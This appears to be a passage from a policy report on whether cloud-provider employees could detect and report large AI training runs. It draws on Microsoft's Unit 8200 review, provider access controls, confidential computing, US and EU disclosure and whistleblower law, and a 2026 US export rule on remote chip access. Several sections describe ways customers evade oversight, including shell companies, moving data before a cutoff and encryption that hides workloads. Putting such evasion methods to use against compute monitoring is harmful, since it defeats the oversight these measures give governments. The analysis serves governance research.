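The second review started from a much more precise allegation. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which brought in technical consultants. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had relied on records including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that Microsoft had not opened the ministry's content at any point. He wrote that the records supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

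Storage records could not show that the files were phone calls. Emails between the engineers might have, but Microsoft has not published any. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that neither Microsoft nor Covington ever examined the data, so nobody outside the military has established what the files contained. Microsoft still disabled the services and, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. A company can stop selling a service on such evidence, but a government accusing another state of breaking a limit on AI training would want stronger evidence.

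Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access 50 days after the Guardian's report, which left the unit plenty of time to react. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the report, and GeekWire cites sources who said it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli officials who said the military had backed up the data before the cutoff and claimed that its operations had not suffered.

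A developer could leave much faster because it would have far less than 8,000 terabytes to move. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or perhaps 15 with the additional data needed to resume training. A provider that took seven weeks to investigate could still stop a run in progress, but the developer could have copied the latest weights on the first day.

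### Departures and new rules in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, was leaving. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that a team from headquarters had come to examine the sales department that dealt with the Defence Ministry. The team summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Headquarters had also gone on to examine how other military units used the systems.

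According to Davies and Abraham, the inquiry looked at whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military after the attacks of 7 October 2023. A provider's employees can evidently be loyal to the customer, especially when the customer is their own country's army. A national AI project could inspire the same loyalty.

Microsoft published its final summary in June 2026. Its findings had not changed since September, and it does not mention the departures. Microsoft promises stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews of how it applies its policies, and a closer look at security clearances that employees hold in some countries outside the United States. Clearances could matter a great deal for a limit on training. A state training a secret model on a commercial cloud could presumably require the project's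 engineers to hold clearances, and they might then risk prosecution if they told even their own headquarters what they had seen.

Microsoft employees can now use an internal channel called Trusted Technology Review to report concerns about how the company develops or deploys its technology, anonymously if they wish. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) also reports that Microsoft has urged employees to speak up. Anonymity may offer little protection on a small project. If only five engineers work on a cluster, a manager who reads a detailed complaint about it can probably guess who wrote it.

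Critics thought the investigation was too narrow. Human Rights Watch and five other organisations wrote to Microsoft, urging it to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities (Human Rights Watch, *Israel/Palestine*, 2025). A review that starts from a newspaper report may well miss things the newspaper's sources did not know about.

### How far the comparison with training holds

Business records should be more useful for enforcing a limit on training than they were in the Unit 8200 case. An analyst can tell from the bill alone whether a customer had enough capacity for 10^26 operations, but would need to know what is in stored audio files to decide whether they amount to mass surveillance.

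The case is less encouraging about whether anyone would ask. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. The surveillance system had been running for about three years before the report appeared. A frontier-scale run may take only three months, so a tip that took three years would arrive long after the developer had finished the model and perhaps replaced it. Some of the Guardian's sources linked the recordings to arrests and airstrikes. An undeclared training run may have no identifiable victims, so fewer people might feel compelled to expose it.

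### The contractual line

Smith said Microsoft did not open the files because of customers' privacy rights. Those rights depend largely on contracts that distinguish customer content from service data, the records a provider creates when it runs and bills for the service.

In its customer agreement, AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. The agreement separately covers "service attributes", such as resource identifiers, permissions and usage statistics, which AWS may process for billing and to investigate fraud, abuse and breaches of the agreement.

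Microsoft's data protection addendum defines customer data as everything the customer provides through the online service, including text, images and software. Microsoft may process this data to provide the service and for a few related business purposes, such as billing and capacity planning. The addendum also limits disclosure of other confidential information that Microsoft handles for the customer, so an employee can't assume she may share a record just because it isn't customer data.

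Google Cloud similarly distinguishes customer data, which it processes on the customer's instructions, from service data, which it may use to detect fraud, abuse and security problems. Service data includes account details and performance measurements. Google's formal definition of service data covers only personal information, so it is narrower than the sense used here.

CoreWeave's standard terms also treat a customer's data differently from information about how the customer uses the service. They are a poor guide to the terms for the largest clusters, because customers such as Meta and OpenAI negotiate individual contracts and disclose only parts of them.

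Model weights, training data and code are customer content under all these arrangements, and chip-hours are service data. Job names are harder to classify, because the customer writes them but the provider's scheduler has to display them. A researcher might call a job "pretrain-1T-part-2", and an engineer would learn more from that name than from a month of power readings. AWS advises customers not to put confidential information in names and tags, because it may use them in billing or diagnostic logs.

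Engineers also need a permitted reason to look at service data. An engineer may read utilisation figures to find a broken chip, but she may be exceeding her authority if she reads them to check whether a customer has complied with a treaty, because the treaty is not part of the customer's contract. Providers could fix this by adding the treaty's training limit to their acceptable-use rules. AWS, for example, could then investigate under its existing permission to look into breaches of the agreement.

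### What the technical barriers leave visible

Engineers may still be able to break a contractual promise. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider could in principle read the customer's memory through the hypervisor. AWS's Nitro system, which runs its modern virtual machines, prevents its staff from doing this. Separate cards handle networking, storage and management, and a much smaller hypervisor divides up the processor and memory. AWS says its employees cannot log in to the host. To repair or restart something, an engineer sends a command through one of a fixed set of administrative interfaces, which check her authorisation and log the request. None of these interfaces can read the customer's memory or encrypted disks. AWS includes this commitment in its service terms. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine AWS's claims.

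Even with Nitro, AWS knows how many machines a customer has, when they start and stop, and how much data the machines exchange. Its standard monitoring service also shows processor load, but it can report how busy the GPUs are only if the customer chooses to run software for this inside the machine.

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox is an approval procedure for customers who switch it on. It works as follows:

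1. The customer reports a fault, and an engineer tries to solve it with ordinary tools and telemetry.
2. If that fails, she requests temporary extra permissions, and Microsoft's internal system checks whether she is entitled to them.
3. If the work would expose customer data, the system sends a request to a person the customer has chosen.
4. The customer approves or refuses. An approval normally lasts eight hours, and an unanswered request expires after four days.

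Customer Lockbox does not apply in some emergencies or to legal demands for data. It also does not restrict access to service data, so a Microsoft engineer could still see the power swings of a large training job even if the customer refused every access request.

Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of when Google staff accessed their content, including the reason and the employee's location but not the employee's name. The listed reasons include reviews that Google itself starts for security, fraud, abuse or compliance. Access Approval requires the customer's consent beforehand, again with exceptions. With either control, an engineer who opened a customer's files to investigate a suspicion would probably alert the customer. Examining service data carries less risk of alerting the customer because these controls do not report such access.

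Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer even from someone who controls the provider's software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read. Before sending any work to a GPU, software inside the virtual machine requests a signed report on the chip's identity and firmware, and checks the signature. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on another key and encrypt the data that pass between them. The GPU blocks attempts to read its memory from outside. Nvidia's H100, the company's first GPU to support confidential computing, also disables its performance counters in this mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing.

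The provider could then no longer take most of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. It could still be able to read power and temperature through the server's hardware controller. On the H100, confidential computing mainly suits work within one server, and encrypting traffic between thousands of servers takes extra effort and can slow the job. Nvidia has advertised its newer Vera Rubin system as the first to extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Even then, Huawei Cloud's method could work, because it doesn't read the data.

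| Control | What it keeps from staff | What staff could still use |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Memory and encrypted disks; usually GPU readings | Number of machines, hours, processor load, network traffic, power |
| Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Content, unless the customer approves or an exception applies | All service data; content during an approved repair |
| Google Access Transparency | Nothing, but the customer can see that somebody looked | All service data |
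| Google Access Approval | Content, unless the customer approves or an exception applies | All service data; content during an approved repair |
| Confidential computing on GPUs | Memory of the processor and GPU; detailed performance counters | Number of chips, hours, power, and the timing and volume of network traffic |

These controls make it harder to tell a large training run from other heavy use, and they prevent the engineer from checking by looking at the program. They do not hide the number of chips, the hours or the electricity used.

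### How Google looks for cryptocurrency miners

Google scans customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency mining, because criminals often break into cloud accounts and mine there, leaving the customer with the bill. Its VM Threat Detection reads the machines' memory from the hypervisor and compares the programs running there with known mining software. It needs no program inside the machine, so an intruder who controls the machine cannot easily switch it off.

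The scans are part of a paid security service, and customers receive the findings and can turn the scanning off. Google has offered eligible subscribers up to $1 million towards the computing costs of mining attacks that it failed to detect. Customers have good reason to agree to the scans, since they are usually the victims of unauthorized mining. Google's terms also forbid customers to mine cryptocurrency without its written approval, a rare example of a provider restricting a type of computation.

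A scan for undeclared training would be technically similar but would have far less recognizable code to look for. Mining programs are widely shared, so Google can keep a list of their characteristic code. A frontier developer writes much of its own training software, and the public libraries it uses are also used for inference. Google's scanner reads the virtual machine's ordinary memory and might miss work on the GPU. It does not work on Google's confidential virtual machines, and a provider has no hypervisor from which to run such a scan on bare metal.

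A developer with something to hide would not buy the service either. A scan for training runs would need a rule requiring every large customer to accept it, and in the United States that rule would raise Lu's constitutional concerns about access to encrypted user data. The mining scanner suggests that customers will accept inspection when it protects them, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept it as a condition of training a model.

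### What may leave the company

An engineer in the United States might have chip-hours, dates and traffic graphs that suggest a customer has broken a limit. The Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. § 2702) distinguishes between content and records. A company that provides computing services to the public may not knowingly disclose a customer's stored content to anyone unless an exception applies. That content includes material created by processing what the customer sent, so it probably includes model weights.

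For records about a customer, the Act prohibits disclosure only to government bodies, and it counts only US federal, state and local bodies as government. Under this Act, a provider could not volunteer a customer's chip-hours to the FBI but could give them to a newspaper and, apparently, to an international inspectorate.

Both prohibitions have exceptions for the customer's consent, for disclosures needed to run the service or protect the provider's own rights, and for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A government can also obtain records through legal process, such as a court order. A provider may give the police content that it comes across by accident if the content appears to concern a crime. This exception would apply to an undeclared training run only if a law had made the run a crime. The emergency exception might cover a model that was about to help someone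 make a weapon, but would be unlikely to cover a training run just because of its size.

Consent is probably the simplest way to make reporting lawful. A licence to train above 10^26 operations could require the developer to let its provider send chip counts and dates to the authority. This would not cover a developer who never applied for a licence, so providers would also need to include such consent in the contract for any sufficiently large cluster.

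The Act is addressed to providers, and it is less clear how it applies to an employee who passes on records against her employer's wishes. Either way, her employer could dismiss her or sue her for breach of confidentiality.

Data protection law applies when the records identify people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a scheduler log that lists the researcher who started each job, because the log contains personal data, but it does not cover a company's total chip-hours. The engineer would need a legal basis for sharing such a log, and further conditions apply if she sends it outside the EU. She could avoid most of these requirements by removing the names, since an inspector mainly needs the number of chips and the times.

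Data protection authorities may also be able to examine customer data that a provider will not look at. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate Microsoft's processing of the Palestinian phone data, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* (2025). Under the GDPR, such an authority can demand access to personal data it needs for an investigation. But its task is to protect personal data, so it would have little reason to count the operations in a training run.

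The number of chips a developer uses, and when, may also be a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity would not cover a letter to a newspaper or, because the official must be American, a report to a foreign inspector. The suspected violation must also be of law, and a political understanding between two governments may not count as law. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access, so an engineer who broke into a customer's files to confirm her suspicion would still be liable for the break-in.

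Trade-secret law would therefore protect an American engineer who reported chip-hours to a federal agency in confidence, but the Stored Communications Act might prohibit her employer from making the same report. A country that joined the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still have to change its own laws on disclosure.

### Whistleblower laws and other people's training runs

California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger from their employer's activities, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A network engineer at CoreWeave would have no protection under these provisions.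 Some Google staff may qualify, because Google trains large models as well as renting out chips, but they would not be protected for reporting on a customer.

A broader California law may help her more. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and its wording does not require the violator to be their employer. If a developer had lied in a declaration required by law, a cloud engineer in California could reasonably argue that this section covered her report.

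New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places safety and reporting duties on large developers but has no whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower law protects reports about an employer's activities, policies or practices. It would not protect an engineer at a cloud provider who reported a customer's training run unless she could show that the provider had knowingly taken part.

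The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 fits a provider's staff much better. It protects people who report breaches in their own organisation or in another one they had contact with through their work. Former employees and people working for contractors and suppliers can also qualify. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can protect a whistleblower from liability for revealing trade secrets, but not from prosecution if she committed a crime to obtain the information. The directive leaves national-security matters to the member states, so it might not have helped an engineer on a project like Unit 8200's.

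A customer that uses 3,800 H100s in Ireland for 90 days at 34% utilisation performs about 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold. If this was a single training run for a model the developer means to sell in the EU, the developer has to notify the Commission. An engineer in Dublin would not see the notification, but she could check the Commission's public list of models with systemic risk. If the model is not on it, the developer might have failed to notify, or the Commission might not have updated the list yet.

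She could report her suspicion inside the company or directly to the authorities. The Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025. The directive protects people who report reasonable suspicions as well as proven breaches. An alarm from software that recognises training might be too weak on its own, but with the chip count and the missing entry it would probably be enough for a report to the AI Office. If she went to a newspaper, the directive would generally protect her only if the authorities had failed to act on an earlier report, if she had reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up, or if the public faced an imminent danger.

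## Chinese developers renting chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Unlike the engineer in Dublin, an engineer in Jakarta who looks after Nvidia chips for a Chinese AI company has no nearby office to write to about the rental, because the rules that might forbid it are American. Until November 2026, many companies believed those rules allowed it.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a year later extended the restriction to sales to Chinese companies in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips but could apparently still rent time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language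 models in South-East Asian data centres, which non-Chinese companies usually owned and ran.

### Three rentals

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced one rental from the chipmaker to the user. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat installed them in a data centre in Jakarta and rented the computing power to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that wanted to train models for finance and scientific work such as drug discovery. The Journal described this as a legal way to use the chips under the rules as people then understood them.

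Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so INF Tech had about 2,300. By the US government's measure of performance, each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At 34% utilisation, the cluster would need almost 22 months to perform 10^26 operations, so a frontier-scale run on these machines alone is very unlikely.

People at each stage of the deal knew different things about the rental. According to the Journal, INF Tech was already lined up as the customer when Indosat bought the servers, so salespeople at Aivres probably knew who would use them. Indosat's account managers dealt with a Shanghai company and knew how many racks it had. A technician in Jakarta could count the racks but may have known the customer only by a code on the door. INF Tech's researchers could work from China over the internet, and the people in Jakarta didn't need to know what the researchers were training.

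The Journal reported another case in June 2025, in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers meant to build the model there and carry it home. Anyone who helped connect the 60 drives would have had a good idea that the job was training. A provider's staff can normally only infer this from power use or network traffic.

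The Chinese company first signed for this rental through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the authorities there began to look more closely at such deals, the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian company instead. The Chinese company registered one with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent. If the Journal's account is right, the employees who negotiated the change knew that the customer was Chinese, but a colleague or inspector who later read only the file would have found a Malaysian company.

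ByteDance's plans in Malaysia were much larger. In March 2026 the Journal reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian provider, to use about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 B200 chips. At 34% utilisation, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in six weeks. A provider that builds a cluster of this size for one customer would struggle to hide the customer's identity from its own planners and engineers. But ByteDance also needs chips to recommend videos on TikTok and to run its chatbot, so employees who knew the cluster was for ByteDance could not infer from that alone that it was for training.

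| | INF Tech | Unnamed Chinese company | ByteDance (as planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Indosat | Apparently the data-centre company | Aolani Cloud |
| Site | Jakarta, under Indosat | Malaysia, under the data-centre company | Malaysia, under Aolani or a landlord |
| Contract holder | INF Tech | A Malaysian company with an offshore parent | ByteDance or an affiliate |
| User | INF Tech's researchers | Engineers from the Chinese company | ByteDance |
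| Hardware | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 300 servers, or 2,400 chips at eight per server | About 36,000 B200s |
| Time for 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation | Almost 22 months | Nearly four years, if the chips were H100s | Six weeks |

These newspaper accounts are based on documents and people familiar with the deals, and they do not establish that any of the companies broke the law.

### Earlier proposals to identify cloud customers

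Before most of these rentals began, Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for large cloud customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They modelled it on the checks that banks make to detect money laundering. The government would set a threshold of computing power and move it as the technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report those that seemed to pose a high risk. The government could then tell a provider to stop serving a customer.

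The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. Of all the US measures, this came closest to making cloud staff report training runs. The requirement to report training relied on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, and no final rule appears to have followed. Even if finalized, the proposal would not have covered the Jakarta rental, because Indosat was renting out its own machines rather than reselling an American company's service.

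A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control access to chips over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

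### The rule of 19 November

The government went ahead without the new law. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published an interim final rule. Such a rule binds companies at once, and the agency invites comments afterwards. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

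BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. Under this section, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to a large amount of computing power. Restricted companies, as this report calls them, are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or one of about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo.

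BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. The threshold applies to the TPP that restricted companies can access, not to the data centre's total. An operator may own 100 million TPP of chips without needing a licence under this section if restricted companies have access to no more than 12 million.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre operator in Thailand buys chips for a Japanese customer and, after that customer leaves, offers them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator must obtain a licence for it, even though the chips have not moved. According to WilmerHale, section 744.24 has no exception for data centres abroad that American companies operate. The section does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there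 have not left the country, so on its wording alone a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

BIS adds up the access at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and copy each other's data, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several linked buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must also add up separate customers. If so, three unrelated Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, even though each is well below it.

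A licence is still required when the data centre's customer is not itself restricted, if the exporter knows that the customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centre operators to need new contract terms, because their present contracts may not give them the right to ask whom their customers work for.

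Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under a note to section 744.24, a seller is also expected to obtain details of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether restricted persons own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to make sure the seller gets an answer. The presumption is less effective against false answers, because a seller in California has few ways to check who is behind a Malaysian company with local directors.

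Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The licence requirement does not apply to computing for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exception covers only systems that do nothing else, so it excludes any tool that generates new text, images or software. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the preamble contradicts this exception by suggesting that data centres serving such systems may continue operating for 90 days but then need a licence.

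The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever rents them, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there too high. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

### How small the threshold is

TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

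TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations with half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. A compliance officer can therefore calculate a customer's TPP without knowing which number format the customer uses. The billing analyst's estimate was so uncertain because it depended on that format.

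According to National Law Review, 758 H100s are enough to exceed 12 million TPP. At 34% utilisation, these chips would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, 15 months to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, and about 45 days to reach 10^24, the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. To finish a 10^26-operation run in 90 days, a customer would need about 50 times as many chips.

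All three rentals were above the limit. INF Tech's racks come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. The 300 servers in Malaysia would come to about three times the limit if they contained H100s, and ByteDance's planned cluster would come to 108 times. An operator who screens customers by this limit would treat a drug-discovery start-up the same as one of the world's largest AI developers.

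TPP is also a measure of capacity, while a limit on training would apply to the total work done. A Chinese company with 700 H100s stays below the BIS threshold however long it keeps them, and over five years at 34% utilisation it could perform nearly 4 × 10^25 operations. One with 800 H100s is above the threshold from the start, though in five hours at the same utilisation it would perform only about 5 × 10^21. Capacity is far easier for staff to check, because they can look up the chips in an inventory without needing telemetry or an assumption about utilisation.

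The check is even easier on newer hardware. Four of Nvidia's GB200 racks have a combined TPP of 10.4 million, and five have 13 million. A technician who knows that a restricted company rents the racks in one room can count them to find out whether the rule applies.

### Were the rentals already illegal?

BIS maintains that some of these rentals have required a licence since 2023 under section 744.23(a)(3) of the regulations. That section requires a licence to export advanced chips to many countries if they are "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and gives the example of a Chinese cloud company located abroad. BIS now says that chips are also "for" a Chinese company if it is the only or main remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

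Many lawyers had read the rules differently. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power was a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. WilmerHale raises both points and doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had always existed without anyone noticing.

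In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that some exporters had come to doubt this after BIS stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule in May 2025. But in the same guidance, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators whose activities otherwise followed the regulations that they did not have to stop using the chips they had. An operator who read this in June could reasonably have kept serving a Chinese customer.

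BIS's interpretation seems most plausible for a rental like INF Tech's, if Indosat bought the servers with that customer already arranged, because those chips were "for" INF Tech in the ordinary sense of the word. The interpretation is much weaker for a shared data centre whose operator buys chips with no particular customer in mind and later finds that Chinese customers account for 55% of the use. Whether that purchase was legal would depend on how many other customers signed up afterwards.

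The employees could not judge for themselves whether the INF Tech contract was legal. If an engineer in Jakarta had asked a lawyer in 2025, the lawyer would probably have said it was. If she asked now, the lawyer might advise her employer to consider reporting itself, and her employer would have a new reason to discourage her from discussing the contract with anyone outside the company.

### What staff will now have on file

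Section 744.24 should give staff more information about their customers than they had in 2025. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks. Two companies would then hold copies, often in different countries, and one of the companies would frequently be American. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients in writing that they will need a licence if they later use the chips for restricted companies above the threshold, which would make it hard for a manager to claim ignorance.

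Whether companies keep some further records depends on how cautious they are. Katten advises operators to ask customers for a statement of intended use, including any model training, and to track the computing power allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites. It also recommends contract terms that ban resale to restricted companies and allow audits.

| Record | Who would probably hold it | What it leaves open |
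|---|---|---|
| Each customer's owners, up to the ultimate parent | Compliance staff at the data centre, with copies at the chip seller | Whether the documents name the real owner |
| Work that customers do for restricted companies | Sales and compliance staff | Clients the customer doesn't mention |
| TPP available to restricted companies across linked sites | Capacity planners | How hard the chips work, and on how many jobs |
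| Statement of intended use, if the operator asks for one | Contract managers | Whether the customer later does something else |
| Report on a recommender system | The supplier and BIS | Whether the same chips also train a model that generates text |
| Licence from BIS | The operator's legal department | Any limit on training, unless BIS adds one as a condition |

The most detailed of these records concern whose chips they are. For a large rental, compliance staff may for the first time have to trace a customer beyond the name on the contract. In the Malaysian suitcase case, they would have had to look past the three local directors and the offshore holding company, and the negotiators who already knew the truth would have had to record it or lie.

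Applying the rule does not require anyone to calculate how many operations a customer performed, or usually to establish whether the customer was training a model. A restricted company that uses 1,000 H100s only to answer chatbot requests exceeds the threshold by as much as one that trains on them. The type of work matters mainly for the recommender exception, and staff would find it hard to check. None of the telemetry experiments tried to distinguish a model that ranks videos from one that writes text. An operator who rented to ByteDance under this exception would have to rely largely on ByteDance's word.

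Staff can more easily find out whether a rental is permitted than whether a training run is, because under section 744.24 the exporter or the data centre needs the licence, not the developer. The legal department of one or the other therefore knows whether there is a licence. An account manager in Kuala Lumpur who sees a Chinese company using five GB200 racks can ask her colleagues whether they have one.

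She would still need to understand the rule, and even professional summaries of it conflict. Jones Day says it applies to companies that people in China own or control, while the wording National Law Review quotes depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singapore company with a Chinese majority shareholder might be restricted under the first description but not the second. Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that the requirements would take effect in 90 days, though they already applied on the day of publication.

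If BIS wanted to use this system to enforce a limit on training, it could make disclosure a condition of each licence. An operator licensed for 40,000 chips might have to report how many it used on a single job and for how long. BIS would then receive the sort of information that Huawei Cloud extracts from network traffic. But most of the world's largest developers are American, and the scheme would not cover their clusters in the US.

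### Nvidia's view from California

Nvidia has considerable influence over the companies that operate these data centres if they want its next generation of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told operators earlier in November 2026 that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. The figure resembles BIS's test for the older rule, under which a Chinese company counts as the main user if it uses more than half of the computing power.

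An operator could meet Nvidia's condition and still need a licence. If a data centre with 40,000 H100s rented 49% of them to a Chinese company, that company would have 19,600 chips, with a combined TPP about 26 times the BIS threshold. At 34% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about six months. The condition may not measure shares of computing power, because "business" could mean revenue. An operator might then meet the condition by selling its other customers expensive storage and support.

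The condition could still create useful witnesses. If Nvidia checks compliance, its account managers must ask operators what share of their business is Chinese, and someone in the operator's finance department must calculate it. Both people would then know that share, which neither had a strong reason to ask about in 2025.

Nvidia also offers operators an optional monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which it previewed in December 2025 for companies that want to keep large numbers of chips working properly. The operator installs a program that reports readings such as utilisation, power use, memory traffic and errors, and a dashboard shows them for each site. Reuters reported at about the same time that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia says the software cannot switch off or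 control a chip.

These readings are similar to the ones Rahman and Tajdari's program used to recognise training, so Nvidia could perhaps learn to identify large runs in data centres around the world. Identifying the customer would be harder, because a chip's health does not depend on who is renting it. A location check would not have helped with INF Tech, because the chips were in Jakarta, as specified in Indosat's order, while the people using them were in Shanghai.

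The service is also voluntary, so an operator with something to hide could decline it. A customer on bare metal would have to agree to install the program. Nvidia could in theory make the software a condition of sale, but foreign buyers might see that as American surveillance of their data centres and switch to Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

### Engineers who answer to another country's law

An employee who reports a breach of section 744.24 will often be reporting her own employer, so whistleblower laws should cover her more easily than they would an engineer who reports a customer. But coverage is still a problem because her employer has broken another country's law.

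Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2010 protects people who report improper conduct to a Malaysian enforcement agency, but not to a foreign one such as BIS. Letting a Chinese company use a computer in Johor over the internet is also not obviously improper under Malaysian law. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, so an engineer who saw workers packing racks into crates for Shenzhen could tell a local authority. The engineer would probably have no local authority to tell if a customer in Shenzhen were using the same racks remotely.

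She could write to BIS, which accepts tips from anyone through its website. The Stored Communications Act, which might stop an American cloud company from volunteering a customer's records to BIS, is unlikely to bind a purely Malaysian provider. But her contract and local confidentiality law would bind her. American whistleblower protections seldom help people who work abroad for foreign companies, and BIS could do little if she lost her job.

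Her employer would have more to lose than an American provider that reported a customer. A small cloud company built around one Chinese client could lose both that client and its supply of Nvidia chips. On BIS's reading of the old rule, it could also face penalties for years of past service. Its managers would have good reason to find out who had talked, and an engineer on a work visa might have to leave the country if they dismissed her.

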